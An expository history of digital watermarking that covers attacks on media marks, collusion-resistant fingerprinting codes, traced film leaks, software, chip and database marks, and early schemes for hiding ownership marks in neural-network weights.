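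Later attacks confirmed this. *On the Need for Signal-Coherent Watermarks*, by Doërr, Dugelay and Kirovski, describes an attack that replaces each small block of a picture or recording with a similar block from elsewhere in the same work. Two patches of sky may look much the same but carry different parts of the secret pattern, so after the swap the detector no longer finds the part it expects. The paper's remedy is a signal-coherent watermark, which marks similar blocks in similar ways.

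Pierre Moulin of the University of Illinois replied to Herley in *Comments on "Why Watermarking is Nonsense"* (2003). He treated detection as the problem of recognising a known signal after it has passed through an unknown channel, and discussed how much computation that takes. He also stressed that the embedder and the detector share a secret key that the attacker lacks. This seems a fair answer to part of the objection. Herley's pirate can choose from countless acceptable versions but can't tell which have lost the mark without access to a detector. The owner can try many possible distortions, though this takes more computation and produces more false matches. But nobody could list every change that leaves a film worth watching, so Moulin's reply doesn't provide the general guarantee that Herley said was missing. Hopper, Molnar and Wagner, in *From Weak to Strong Watermarking*, likewise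 complained that researchers had proposed and broken many schemes while giving little attention to a formal definition of security.

Cox, Doërr and Furon (2006), in *Watermarking Is Not Cryptography*, blamed some of the confusion on borrowed vocabulary. In a good cipher, a key with one wrong bit is useless, but an attacker who knows most of a watermark's secret pattern can subtract most of the mark. For spread-spectrum marks, getting 70% of the entries right is enough to remove the mark and keep good quality. A random guess at a pattern of *n* entries therefore succeeds with probability of about 2^(−0.12*n*), not 2^(−*n*).

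A pattern of 1,000 entries is then equivalent to about 120 bits, which is still far too many to guess. The more serious problem is that marked works leak information about the pattern. In the simple scheme, averaging roughly 500 different pictures that carry the same pattern would give a good enough estimate of it.

Cox and colleagues recommended keeping cryptography and watermarking in separate layers, so that cryptography encrypts or signs the message and the watermark only carries the bits. Cryptography prevents strangers from reading or forging the message but is, they wrote, "absolutely useless against watermark removal". They also reported no progress on a mark that anyone could read but only the owner could remove. Several researchers had tried using one key to embed and another to detect, by analogy with public-key cryptography, but anyone who learned the detection key could compute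 a slightly different picture in which the detector would miss the mark.

### Recipients who compare their copies

Tracing marks avoid some of these problems because the owner can run the detector in private. But every copy is different, so customers can compare copies to find and change parts of the mark. If customers 5 and 6 receive a film marked with their numbers in binary, 0101 and 0110, they can see that only the last two bits differ. They can then set both of those bits to 1 and release a copy marked 0111, which is customer 7's number.

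Shaw and Boneh (1994), in *Collusion-Secure Fingerprinting for Digital Data*, a report that they presented at a cryptography conference the following year, looked for codes that would survive such comparisons. They relied on what researchers call the marking assumption, that colluders can change only the bits on which their copies differ. Their basic code for four customers looks like this:

| | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
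|---|---|---|---|
| Customer 1 | 1111 | 1111 | 1111 |
| Customer 2 | 0000 | 1111 | 1111 |
| Customer 3 | 0000 | 0000 | 1111 |
| Customer 4 | 0000 | 0000 | 0000 |

Real blocks are much longer, and the owner scatters their positions through the work in a secret order. Only customer 2 has different bits in blocks 1 and 2. If customers 1 and 3 collude, they see differences in both blocks but can't tell which block each position belongs to, so 1s will turn up about equally often in the two blocks whatever they do. A clear jump between blocks 1 and 2 therefore implicates customer 2. At least one colluder can always be identified this way, because block 1 contains no 1s unless customer 1 took part, and block 3 contains only 1s unless customer 4 did. If neither took part, the proportion of 1s has to jump somewhere in between.

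This code becomes very long when there are many customers. Boneh and Shaw combined it with a second code to serve large numbers of them, but the length still grew with roughly the fourth power of the number of colluders. In 2003 Gábor Tardos designed a code whose length grows with the square of that number, and proved that no code could improve on his by more than a constant factor.

In Tardos's method, the owner chooses a secret probability *p* for each position, then gives each customer a 1 there with that probability. When a copy leaks, the owner scores every customer at each position where the copy has a 1. A customer who also has a 1 gains √((1 − *p*)/*p*) points, and one who has a 0 loses √(*p*/(1 − *p*)). If *p* is 0.1, a match gains 3 points and a mismatch loses a third of a point. An innocent customer matches one time in ten, so the gains and losses cancel on average. Colluders match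 more often because they built the leaked copy from their own copies.

With suitable probabilities, the group's total score rises by about the same amount per position however it mixes its copies, so each of *c* colluders gains about 1/*c* of that amount. An innocent customer's score drifts from zero only in proportion to the square root of the code's length. Telling colluders from innocent customers therefore takes a length proportional to *c*².

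Nuida, Hagiwara and colleagues, in *Optimal probabilistic fingerprinting codes using optimal finite random variables*, give the length of Tardos's code as 100*c*² times the natural logarithm of *N*/ε, rounded up, where *N* is the number of customers and ε is the accepted chance of an error. For a billion customers, four colluders and a one-in-a-million chance of error, the logarithm rounds up to 35 and the code needs 100 × 16 × 35 = 56,000 bits. Nuida and colleagues shortened the code by choosing the probabilities from a small set:

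| Colluders | Tardos's code, bits | Nuida and colleagues' code, bits |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 56,000 | 21,800 |
| 8 | 224,000 | 77,200 |
| 16 | 896,000 | 278,000 |
| 32 | 3.6 million | 1.0 million |

Reducing the number of customers shortens the code much less than reducing the number of colluders. With 6,000 customers instead of a billion, Tardos's code for four colluders still needs 36,800 bits.

Hartung and Kutter reported a best rate of 50 bits per second for a mark that survived ordinary processing. At that rate a two-hour film holds 360,000 bits, which is enough for eight colluders with either code. A mark that must survive rougher treatment carries far fewer bits.

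If more customers collude than the code allows for, the owner may fail to identify anyone, but the risk of accusing an innocent customer stays negligible. For evidence, missing a culprit is the better error. The guarantee against missing the culprits still depends on the marking assumption, which Cox and colleagues accept for marks that embed each bit separately. Some newer marks packed in more data by making neighbouring bits depend on each other, so changing one bit can garble several that the colluders had in common, which violates the assumption.

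### Preview copies and cinemas

Film studios send preview copies, called screeners, to people who vote on awards. In autumn 2003 the major studios banned them for fear of piracy. After protests they agreed to send individually coded videocassettes to Oscar voters who promised in writing to look after them. A few months later a copy of *Something's Gotta Give* appeared online. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Screener Ends Up on the Internet*, the copy carried visible and hidden markings that identified it as the one sent to the actor Carmine Caridi.

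According to the FBI's announcement, *Chicago Man Arrested For Criminal Copyright Infringement* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2004), Caridi had sent nearly every screener he received, about 60 a year, to a man near Chicago named Russell Sprague for at least three years. Agents searched Sprague's home and seized hundreds of screeners and copying equipment. When Sprague pleaded guilty that April, the U.S. Department of Justice (2004) reported that marks in seven films posted online all led to Caridi, who admitted sending the tapes.

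The Academy's board voted unanimously to expel Caridi, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Academy ousts actor involved in ‘screener’ flap*. In November a federal judge ordered him to pay $300,000, the maximum of $150,000 for each of two films, according to Warner Bros.'s *Carmine Caridi, Motion Picture Academy Member Who Handed Over His Awards Screeners* (2004).

This is probably the best-documented success of a tracing mark. The studios had recorded which tape went to whom before anything leaked, so nobody could suspect them of choosing a convenient mark afterwards. The mark could only identify whose tape it was, while Caridi's admission and the search established who had copied it.

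In December 2015, pirates posted Quentin Tarantino's *The Hateful Eight* before its release. The Next Web's *Pirated movie traced to Hollywood executive* (2015) reports that a watermark linked the copy to a disc sent to Andrew Kosove, co-head of the production company Alcon Entertainment. An office assistant had signed for the delivery. Kosove denied any wrongdoing, and the group that posted the film said it had received the disc "from a guy on the street" (Chew, 2015, *Pirates Apologize For Leaking Quentin Tarantino’s New Film*).

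Cinemas pose a different problem, because anyone in the audience can film the screen. Seven Hollywood studios published a common specification for digital projection in July 2005, which Bilgin and Marcellin, in *JPEG2000 for Digital Cinema*, summarise. The playback equipment has to add a mark to both the picture and the sound as the film runs. The mark carries at least 35 bits:

- 16 bits for the time, to within 15 minutes over a year
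- 19 bits for the location, enough for about 524,000 places

Every five minutes of film must carry all 35 bits, and the owner may use up to 30 minutes of a recording to recover them. That is about one bit every nine seconds, some 300 times slower than the JAWS system at its lowest rate. The studios gave up nearly all the capacity to get a mark that could survive recording by a camcorder in the back row. This leaves no room for a collusion code, since Tardos's 56,000 bits would take 133 hours of film at this rate. Pirates who mixed recordings from several cinemas could therefore, in principle, confuse the detector.

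Most apparently didn't bother. TorrentFreak's *Pirate Movie Cammers Plagued UK Cinemas After COVID Shut Them Down* cites an industry report on two copies of a new film, both made by the same offender, that forensic analysis traced to two London cinemas six miles apart in May 2021. Piracy Monitor's *Digital Cinema Specfication v1.4 includes anti-piracy guidelines* reports that the 2020 version of the specification still recommends forensic marks.

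### Broadcasts and Blu-ray players

Watermarks found a use in radio ratings, where hardly anyone wants to remove them. In American cities, the research company Arbitron had stations embed inaudible codes in their programmes and gave volunteers a small device, the Portable People Meter, that picked the codes up. A station that lost its code would have fewer listeners counted in the ratings. In the 2010s, some stations bought equipment to make their codes easier to detect.

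Television adopted something similar. A TV set connected through a cable box may receive only the picture and sound, without the data the broadcaster sent with them. *Video Watermark Emission* (2016), from ATSC, the body that sets American digital television standards, specifies a mark that carries such data in the picture itself. The mark has to survive a change of compression format, but it "is not intended to be a tamper-resistant or indelible watermark", and anyone who handles the signal on the way to the set can erase it.

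Cinavia was a much more ambitious scheme and came closest to what SDMI had wanted. Verance, whose mark had been in the SDMI contest, designed it to survive in a film's soundtrack through compression and even recording with a microphone in a cinema. From February 2012, the licensing body for Blu-ray encryption required new players to include a detector. A player that found the mark on an ordinary copied disc would mute the sound or stop the film after a while.

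The mark was robust, and owners of copied discs complained about it a great deal. But it restricted only licensed players. People could play a copied film on a computer or a media box that had no detector, and companies sold software advertised as defeating the mark. Much like the copy-control flag on digital tapes in the 1980s, the mark relied on machines owned by the people it was meant to restrain.

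### Why platforms match content instead

YouTube and other large sites needed to recognise copyrighted material in their users' uploads. YouTube's Content ID, which dates from 2007, computes fingerprints from reference recordings that rights holders supply and compares every upload with these fingerprints. When it finds a match, the rights holder can block the video, track it or take the advertising revenue. Google reported in 2016 that the system handled 98% of copyright management on YouTube.

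Watermarks could not have done this job, because decades of recordings already existed without them. Even for a new film, one unmarked copy is enough to supply everyone. Platforms would also have had to run a detector for each rival marking system. Matching also leaves no separate signal for a pirate to remove. Uploaders can still try to evade it by mirroring the picture or changing the pitch, so Herley's problem does not disappear. But matching relies on the same sounds and images that the audience wants, so a change that disguises a song completely tends to spoil it too.

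However, matching can't tell one copy of a film from another. Alex Terpstra of Civolution, which sold both fingerprinting and watermarking, rightly said in IF Magazine that fingerprints identify works already in circulation, while a watermark can trace the source of a particular copy.

Streaming services now use tracing marks on that basis. In 2023 DASH-IF, an industry group for streaming standards, published a specification for one method. The server holds two versions of each short segment of a film, marked A and B, and each subscriber receives a different sequence of As and Bs. Twenty segments are enough to give a million subscribers different sequences, but not enough to keep tracing reliable if subscribers compare their copies. The marking happens on the server, which keeps security-sensitive code out of customers' devices.

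### The BOWS contests

Two public contests tested what attackers could do with access to a detector. ECRYPT, a European research network for cryptology, ran the first, Break Our Watermarking System (BOWS), from December 2005 to June 2006. Entrants had to remove the mark from three pictures while changing them as little as possible, and a website reported whether the detector still found the mark. The organisers did not disclose the watermarking method.

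Scott Craver, who had helped devise the ambiguity attack and break the SDMI marks, led the winning team. The team submitted pictures with chosen components severely damaged and noted which pictures the detector still accepted. If the detector still found the mark, detection didn't depend on the damaged components, so each result narrowed down where the mark was. The team could then attack only the components that held it. ECRYPT (2007) collected the papers from a workshop that September on whether knowing the algorithm helps an attacker.

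Patrick Bas and Teddy Furon organised a second contest in 2007 and 2008 with a stronger mark called Broken Arrows. In its last stage they released 10,000 pictures marked with the same key. Bas and Andreas Westfeld later published two ways of estimating the key from such a collection. *Watermarking Is Not Cryptography*, a 2006 paper that Furon wrote with two others, had described this kind of leak.

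By then enthusiasm had cooled. In *Past and Future of Digital Watermarking* (2008), Ton Kalker, one of the designers of JAWS, said that the technique was well understood as hidden communication but had made no major impact on copyright or copy protection, and that one of the main reasons was that people understood its security poorly. Many researchers moved to related problems, such as detecting hidden messages and exposing edited photographs. In 2009 the San Jose conference that had included watermarking in its title for a decade became "Media Forensics and Security" for two years. The workshop that began in Cambridge in 1996 merged with another in 2013. Researchers reused the 10,000 BOWS pictures to test programs that detect steganography.

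### The uses that lasted

| Use | Who has a detector | Who gains by removing the mark | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awards previews | The studio and its contractors | A recipient who leaks | Leaks traced to named recipients |
| Cinema projection | The studios and their contractors | People filming the screen | Recordings traced to cinemas |
| Radio ratings | The ratings company | Almost nobody | Routine use |
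| Blu-ray players | Every owner of a player | Anyone with a copied disc | Copied films moved to other players |
| SDMI's music screen | Every owner of a device | Anyone with copied music | Abandoned |

The successful uses kept the detector away from attackers or gave them little reason to attack. Those that traced leaks also started from a list of recipients or cinemas, so the owner only had to choose among known candidates. It is hard to say which of these conditions matters most, because they usually occurred together. Keeping the detector private seems the most important for tracing, since a pirate without it can't check whether an attempt to remove the mark worked, and may end up in court if it didn't.

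Known cases probably make tracing marks look more effective than they were, because a pirate who successfully removed a mark would leave no case to report. None of the successes settled a dispute over ownership. Nobody doubted that Warner Bros. owned *The Last Samurai*, and the mark helped the studio find out which of several thousand copies had leaked.

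## 1996 to 2016: marks in software, chip designs and databases

Two companies can legitimately build programs or chips that do the same job, so a hidden mark could help show that one copied the other. Marks in pictures rely on changes too small to see, but a small change to a program or chip can stop it from working. Fidelity here means that the marked object still works correctly. Because there are many ways to do the same job, the owner can hide a mark by choosing one that encodes a secret. Neural networks can also do the same job in many ways, and researchers later used this to hide marks in the networks' weights.

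### Constraints in chip designs

In the 1990s the number of transistors that fit on a chip was growing by 58% a year, while the number that one engineer could design was growing by only 21%. Chip companies responded by buying ready-made blocks of circuitry, and the sellers wanted a way to recognise their blocks in other people's chips. *Watermarking Techniques for Intellectual Property Protection* (Kahng, Lach and colleagues, 1998) proposed hiding the mark in the design process. Laying out a chip means solving a series of optimisation problems, each with a huge number of acceptable solutions. The owner turns a signature into extra constraints, adds them to one of these problems and lets the usual software solve it. The resulting layout satisfies constraints that a rival would have no reason to satisfy.

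Their small example is a logic puzzle with 14 variables, each true or false, and 30 conditions. Of the 16,384 possible combinations of values, 556 meet every condition. Each letter of the signature stands for one variable being true or false, and every three letters make a new condition, so "cat" becomes "variable 2 is true, or variable 1 is true, or variable 10 is false". A signature that named their topic and university added 38 conditions and left only 2 of the 556 solutions. If all solutions are equally likely, someone who solved the original puzzle without knowing the signature would have a 2 in 556 chance, or about 0.4%, of finding one of those two.

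Real chips have much more room. Suppose a signal has to pass through a chain of ten components within 50 nanoseconds. The owner can replace this limit with two, 20 nanoseconds for the first half of the chain and 30 for the second. Any layout that meets both also meets the original limit, but a layout designed for the original limit will meet both by chance at most half the time. If the owner splits *n* limits in this way, and an unmarked design satisfies each split with probability *p*, the chance that it fails no more than *b* of them is

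P = *p*ⁿ + C(*n*, 1)·*p*ⁿ⁻¹(1 − *p*) + … + C(*n*, *b*)·*p*ⁿ⁻ᵇ(1 − *p*)ᵇ.

With 100 splits and *p* = 1/2, an unmarked design satisfies them all with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹. If later changes to the marked design break ten of them, the chance that an unmarked design satisfies at least 90 is still only 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁷. A large chip has several million such limits, so a hundred more hardly affect its quality. The formula assumes that the splits are independent. Kahng and colleagues admit that this is often untrue, but consider it a very good approximation when the owner adds few enough constraints.

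Bob, the impostor of the ownership disputes, can still try signatures until one fits Alice's design. Kahng and colleagues suggested accepting a signature only if the probability of a design matching it by chance is 2⁻⁵⁶ or less. Each added constraint with an even chance of being satisfied by accident doubles Bob's work, so with 80 of them he would need 2⁸⁰ tries. Alice had to accept a less robust mark to get that margin in a photograph, but a chip has more than enough constraints. Nothing can stop Bob from solving the marked problem again from scratch, but he would then have to redo every later stage of the design, which is much of the work he wanted to steal.

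The mark has this protection only if it is part of the working design. Kahng and colleagues also described hiding bits in the settings of unused outputs on a field-programmable gate array, a chip that its buyer configures after manufacture. On a model with 1,024 logic blocks, a design that leaves a fifth of the outputs unused has room for 2,457 bits, with no loss of speed or space. But a pirate who can interpret the configuration file can also overwrite those bits without any loss.

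### Low-order digits in databases

A table of data leaves less room for a mark, because most entries have one correct value. Agrawal and Kiernan (2002) pointed out in *Watermarking Relational Databases* that many entries are measurements whose last digits fall within the measurement error. For centuries, publishers had put small errors in logarithm tables to catch copiers.

The rows of a database have no fixed order, and a pirate may delete some or add others. The IBM researchers therefore tied each mark to the row's identifier, such as a part number, which a pirate usually has to keep. The embedder puts the identifier and the owner's secret key through a one-way hash. The resulting number determines whether to mark the row at all, which column to use, and which of the last few binary digits to set. Another hash determines whether that digit becomes a 0 or a 1. About half of the chosen digits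 already have the right value and stay as they are. To find the mark, a detector with the key repeats the calculation and counts the digits that match, without needing the original table.

In an unmarked table, each chosen digit matches with probability 1/2. If the detector checks 10 rows, the probability that at least 9 match is (10 + 1)/1,024, or about 1%. If a table has a million rows and the scheme marks one in 10,000, the detector checks 100 rows, and the probability that at least 80 match by chance is 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, about one in 1.8 billion.

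A pirate who doesn't know which rows carry the mark has to alter many that don't. Agrawal and Kiernan calculated that flipping the digit where a mark could be in 40% of the million rows would give the pirate a 64% chance of defeating those 100 marks. That figure applies when the detector's false-positive rate is 1%. If the owner requires 80 matches, the pirate has to spoil only 21 of the 100 marks, and changing a quarter of the rows would usually be enough. Marking 1,000 rows instead of 100 mostly solves this. A threshold of about 600 matches then keeps the false-positive rate near 10⁻¹⁰, and the pirate again has to change about 40% of the rows.

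If buyers don't care about the last digits, a pirate can destroy the mark by randomising them in every row, as with the last-bit marks of 1994. Agrawal and Kiernan answered that the owner keeps the number of affected digits secret, so the pirate has to guess and will introduce far more errors than the owner did. That protects the mark only if the table can't tolerate the extra errors. Li and Deng's *Publicly Verifiable Ownership Protection for Relational Databases* also raised the familiar problem that the owner has to reveal the key in court.

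### Marks in programs

In *Software Watermarking*, Collberg and Thomborson (1999) divided marks in programs into static ones, which sit in the program file, and dynamic ones, which appear only when the program runs.

| Kind of mark | Where it is | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Static, in data | In stored text or pictures, such as a copyright notice | A pirate can break up and scatter the stored data |
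| Static, in code | In the order of instructions | Ordinary optimisation changes the order |
| Dynamic, "Easter egg" | In a visible response to an unusual input | Once people know the input, they can find the code and disable it |
| Dynamic, in the execution trace | In the sequence of operations that a secret input sets off | Rewriting the code changes the sequence |
| Dynamic, in data structures | In what the program has in memory after a secret input | Depends on the structure; some are hard to disguise |

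The order of a program's parts can encode information. A program that chooses among ten branches can list them in 3.6 million orders, enough for 21 bits. A 1996 Microsoft patent by Davidson and Myhrvold describes hiding a serial number in the order of a program's blocks of code. IBM had earlier argued in litigation that the order in which its PC-AT software saved and restored certain values was a signature of its work. IBM had apparently not chosen that order as a mark, so it was a fingerprint in the sense used here.

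Pirates, like owners, can rewrite a program completely as long as it still behaves the same, whereas they can change a picture only in ways that viewers will tolerate. Programs called obfuscators already did this rewriting automatically, and Collberg and Thomborson considered all static marks "inherently flawed". Obfuscation can also help the owner, because giving every customer a differently scrambled copy prevents pirates from finding the tracing marks by comparing copies.

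Collberg and Thomborson proposed hiding a number in the shape of a data structure. The number is the product of two large primes chosen by the owner, who adds code that builds a ring of linked records in memory only when someone enters a secret series of inputs. Each record has one pointer to the next record and another that encodes a digit. A pointer to nothing stands for 0, a pointer to the record itself for 1, a pointer to the next record for 2, and so on round the ring. A ring of 255 records can hold 2,040 bits. To claim a program, the owner enters the secret inputs, reads the number from memory and reveals its two prime factors, which nobody else could feasibly work out.

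Most ways of rewriting code don't affect the structures that the code builds. A pirate could disrupt them by adding false pointers or splitting each record in two, but a pirate who didn't know which structure held the mark would have to do this throughout the program, which uses a lot of memory. The method doesn't protect a valuable module that someone cuts out and reuses elsewhere. It also doesn't stop a pirate from adding a second mark, and Collberg and Thomborson knew of no technique for media or software that prevented this. At least four American patents covered software watermarking by the time Palsberg, Krishnaswamy and colleagues tested the method in *Experience with Software Watermarking* (2004).

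### Why a perfect mark can be removed

Cryptographers wanted to know whether any method could work for every program. In *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, first presented in 2001 and published in full later, Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010) set three main conditions for a software watermark:

- The marked program computes exactly the same function as the original and is not unreasonably longer.
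- The detector reads back the hidden message, and for a random key it almost never finds a mark in an unmarked program.
- Nobody who has the marked program can efficiently produce an unmarked one with exactly the same function, unless they could have done so just by running it and looking at its answers.

The exception in the third condition is unavoidable because someone who can learn a function completely from its outputs can write a new program for it without opening the marked one.

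Barak and colleagues proved that no scheme meets these conditions for all programs if one-way functions exist, which nearly all cryptography assumes. If marking and detection are both efficient, the result holds without that assumption. For the proof, they constructed a family of programs whose answers reveal almost nothing about them. But anyone who has a working version, however disguised, can quickly reconstruct the original source code. A pirate with the marked version can therefore recover the unmarked original.

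Nobody would write such programs in practice, so marks might still work for ordinary software. Barak and colleagues therefore looked at a much weaker requirement: for every efficient attack, there is some program and message for which the attack fails with more than a negligible probability. They showed that even this is impossible if an efficient *indistinguishability obfuscator* exists. Such an obfuscator rewrites programs so that, if two programs have the same length and compute the same function, nobody can efficiently tell which one a rewritten version came from.

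The pirate simply runs the marked program through the obfuscator. To see why this removes the mark, imagine padding the original program with useless instructions until it is as long as the marked one. The two programs then have the same length and, because the mark changes nothing, the same function. The detector almost never finds a mark in the obfuscated original. If it often found one in the obfuscated marked program, it would be telling the two apart, which the obfuscator rules out. The pirate doesn't need the key or any idea of where the mark was. (The proof also assumes that the length of a marked program depends only on the lengths of the original, the message and the key.)

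In 2001 nobody knew whether such obfuscators could exist. Cryptographers proposed a plausible construction in 2013, but it was far too slow for a pirate to use on real software.

### Allowing a few wrong answers

The argument that an obfuscator can remove a watermark applies only to marks that leave every answer unchanged, because the obfuscator guarantees nothing about programs that compute different functions. Barak and colleagues suggested that an owner could change the answer to one randomly chosen input and then use an obfuscator to hide the change, which might protect the mark.

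A pirate can change a few answers just as the owner can, so a definition of security must include a limit on how many. Hopper and colleagues expressed this limit through a measure of similarity, which for programs might be the share of inputs on which two programs agree. They compared a real scheme with an imaginary one that keeps a list of everything it has marked and reports a mark in anything similar to an item on the list. A scheme is secure if an attacker who can use its embedder and detector has almost no chance of removing the mark from a work that the owner chose, or of finding a mark in something unlike anything the owner marked.

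This covers removal attacks, copied marks and some ambiguity attacks at once. It leaves out attacks in which the attacker chooses the key, so it doesn't settle disputes with someone like Bob, who can pick a key after seeing Alice's work.

Whether a secure scheme exists depends on which works count as similar. Suppose the works are random strings of bits, and two strings are similar if they differ in at most δ places. The detector should find the mark in strings near the marked version, but usually not in strings near the unmarked original. Some strings are near both, and the detector can give only one answer for each. Hopper and colleagues showed that an attacker can then succeed with a probability of about 1/2^(δ+1), which is one in 1,024 if δ is 9. They also described an artificial setting in which a secure scheme exists, so no general argument can rule out secure marks for every kind of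 work.

In 2016 *Watermarking Cryptographic Capabilities*, by Cohen, Holmgren and colleagues, showed how to mark certain cryptographic programs, including pseudorandom functions, which use a secret key to turn inputs into random-looking outputs. The method assumes that indistinguishability obfuscators exist, and the marked program may give wrong answers on a share of inputs too small for any user to notice. Allowing these errors makes it possible to ensure that no efficient attacker can produce an unmarked program that is right on even a small fraction of inputs.

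Roughly, the marked program gives unusual answers on a sparse, secret set of inputs that an attacker can't tell apart from the rest. A program that copies the ordinary answers will therefore usually copy the unusual ones too. Anyone can run the detector, but only the owner can embed marks, a combination the DVD plan lacked.

The proof relies on the fact that a pseudorandom function's outputs on some inputs reveal nothing useful about its outputs on others. Neural networks, by contrast, are useful because what they learn from some examples helps them answer new ones. Distillation can therefore produce a good approximation of a network, which comes close to the case that Barak and colleagues had to exclude, where a pirate can copy the marked program without looking inside it.

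## 2017 to 2023: the first marks hidden in the weights of neural networks

In *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017) proposed hiding marks in a neural network's weights. As far as they knew, nobody had done this before. Yusuke Uchida, who had published in 2011 on recognising copied videos by their fingerprints, worked with Yuki Nagai and Shigeyuki Sakazawa at KDDI Research, the laboratory of a Japanese telephone company. Their co-author Shin'ichi Satoh worked at the National Institute of Informatics in Tokyo.

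Training a large image-recognition network took several weeks on the best hardware of the time, so people shared trained networks on websites and adapted them to new tasks. The four researchers expected marketplaces for networks to follow, like those for videos and apps. *Digital Watermarking for Deep Neural Networks*, a longer version of the paper, argues that trained networks could count as intellectual property, because two companies can use the same design and still differ in the weights they paid to train. It sets aside whether copyright law covers a trained network and deals only with the technical side. A mark in a network therefore supported a claim with an unsettled legal basis, unlike a photographer's mark, which referred to an accepted right.

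They adopted the five usual requirements from the literature on media watermarking, including Hartung and Kutter's tutorial, and redefined only fidelity and robustness to suit networks. The list omits false positives and ambiguity attacks, although the argument over who owns a marked picture had depended on both.

The paper describes three situations in which a mark can be embedded. The owner can embed it while training the network from scratch, or later by fine-tuning the finished network, which makes it possible to give each customer a separate tracing mark. A platform can also embed it on the owner's behalf without the original training labels, by training the network further on its own answers.

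### How the weights carry the bits

These networks recognise images with filters, small grids of weights that slide over the picture and respond to patterns. In the main experiment, the marked layer had 64 filters of 576 weights each. The detector first averages the filters position by position, which leaves 576 numbers, called *w*. The average doesn't depend on the order of the filters, which anyone can shuffle without changing the network's answers by adjusting the next layer to match.

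The key, *X*, is a table of random numbers from a bell curve, with a row for each bit and a column for each number in *w*. To read bit *j*, the detector computes

*s*ⱼ = *X*ⱼ₁*w*₁ + *X*ⱼ₂*w*₂ + … + *X*ⱼₘ*w*ₘ

and reports a 1 if the sum is zero or more and a 0 if it is negative. This closely resembles the correlation test for a mark in a picture. Each bit is spread over all the weights, much as the NEC group had spread a mark over a thousand frequencies.

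To write the bits, the owner changes what training tries to minimise. Normally that is a measure of the network's mistakes, *E*₀. The owner adds a penalty, *E*ᵣ, for sums that have the wrong sign:

*E* = *E*₀ + λ*E*ᵣ.

The constant λ sets how much the mark counts relative to the task, and was 0.01 in the experiments. The program converts each sum *s* into a number between 0 and 1, *y* = 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)). It then adds −ln *y* to the penalty if the owner wants a 1, and −ln(1 − *y*) if the owner wants a 0.

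Suppose *w* has only three numbers and the owner wants the message 1 0.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key for bit 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Key for bit 2 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| *w* before the step | 0.300 | −0.200 | 0.100 |
| *w* after the step | 0.398 | −0.133 | −0.040 |

At first, the sum for bit 1 is 0.3 − 0.4 − 0.1 = −0.2 and the sum for bit 2 is −0.3 − 0.2 + 0.2 = −0.3. Both bits read 0, so the first is wrong, and the penalty is 0.80 + 0.55 = 1.35. Training moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty. After one step of size 0.1, the sums are 0.17 and −0.61, the bits read 1 0, and the penalty has fallen to 1.04. In a real network, training for the task changes the same weights at the same time, but training takes more than 150,000 small steps, and there are many good settings of the weights.

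Uchida and colleagues also tried simpler keys. One stored each bit in a single number of *w*, and another in the difference between two numbers. Both made the network slightly worse and left obvious traces in the weights, such as the many weights that clustered around 2 with the single-number key. The random key left the distribution of the weights looking almost normal, so they used it from then on.

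### Why the owner can't just edit the weights

The researchers tried marking a trained network directly, as a photographer marks a finished picture by changing its pixels. They searched for the smallest change to *w* that would produce the right bits, ignoring the network's task. The network sorted small pictures from the standard CIFAR-10 collection into ten classes, such as dogs and trucks. Before the change, it got 8.04% of the test pictures wrong.

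| Weight given to the mark | Wrong bits | Error on the task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 8.04% |
| 1 | 32% | 8.52% |
| 10 | 0% | 10.57% |
| 100 | 0% | 13.00% |

By the time a search for small changes to the weights had embedded all the bits correctly, the network was making about 30% more mistakes. The harm from changing a weight depends on all the other weights, whereas a change of one brightness level does about the same small harm to any pixel in a busy part of a picture. The search looked only at the size of the change, so it couldn't take this into account. When the owner embeds the mark by training, the other weights adjust to it. A finished network can also be marked this way. After further training on the same pictures, a network had an error of 7.70% with the mark and 7.66% without.

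### What the mark survived

With a 256-bit mark embedded from the start of training, the error was 7.97%, compared with 8.04% for the unmarked network. The difference is seven pictures out of 10,000 and is probably due to chance. All 256 bits were read back correctly. If the owner fixed the key beforehand and the bits read from an unmarked network behave like coin flips, the chance that all 256 would match is 1 in 2²⁵⁶.

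The researchers then fine-tuned marked networks without the penalty. One trained further on the same pictures, while another learned 101 kinds of object from a different collection before switching to the ten classes. Both kept every bit of the mark. However, the marked layer was near the input, where the researchers suggest weights change less during fine-tuning than they do near the output.

Pruning did little damage either. Setting the smallest 65% of the marked layer's weights to zero left every bit intact, and at 80% only two of the 256 bits were wrong. Small weights contribute little to the sums, so removing them rarely changes a sign. The test was realistic, since published compression methods of the time removed between 16% and 78% of the weights in comparable layers of two well-known networks. However, it pruned only one layer.

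The number of bits that fit depends on how many numbers *w* contains. With 576 numbers, the layer held 1,024 bits without mistakes, but got 28% of 2,048 bits wrong. A layer with 1,152 numbers held all 2,048, though the network lost some accuracy. This agrees with a 1965 proof by Thomas Cover, which implies that random sums of this type can take any desired signs as long as there are no more than about twice as many sums as numbers.

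Overwriting was more serious. An attacker who knows the method can train the network a little further with a second mark and a different key. The longer version of the paper reports how many bits of the original 256-bit mark were then wrong:

| Length of the second mark | Layer with 576 averaged weights | Layer with 1,152 | Layer with 2,304 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 bits | 31% | 9% | 0.4% |
| 512 bits | 41% | 24% | 7% |
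| 1,024 bits | 51% | 43% | 20% |
| 2,048 bits | 53% | 51% | 36% |

The attack did not reduce the network's accuracy, at least in the two larger layers, where the error stayed below 8%. For an owner who only needs to detect the mark, the damage is slightly less than the figures suggest. An unmarked network would get 31% or fewer of 256 bits wrong only about once in two billion tries, so the mark in the top left cell is still easy to detect. At 41% the odds are about one in 400, and at 51% the mark can no longer be detected. The pirate in these tests also knew which layer to attack. A pirate who didn't would have to overwrite several layers or all of them, which takes more computation. Either way, the network now contains the pirate's mark as well, and the dispute is then about which mark came first and whether a key was forged.

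### The copy that doesn't carry the mark

The longer paper also tested distillation by training a new network, starting from random weights, on the marked network's answers to the CIFAR-10 pictures. The new network got 8.40% of the test pictures wrong, compared with 8.05% for the marked one. When the 256-bit mark was read from the new network, 54% of the bits were wrong, about what chance would give.

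The researchers had expected that a copy made from the network's answers would not contain the mark, and a better way of hiding the mark in the weights alone would not change this. The method deliberately leaves the answers almost unchanged, and the less the mark affects them, the less reason there is for a copy to contain it.

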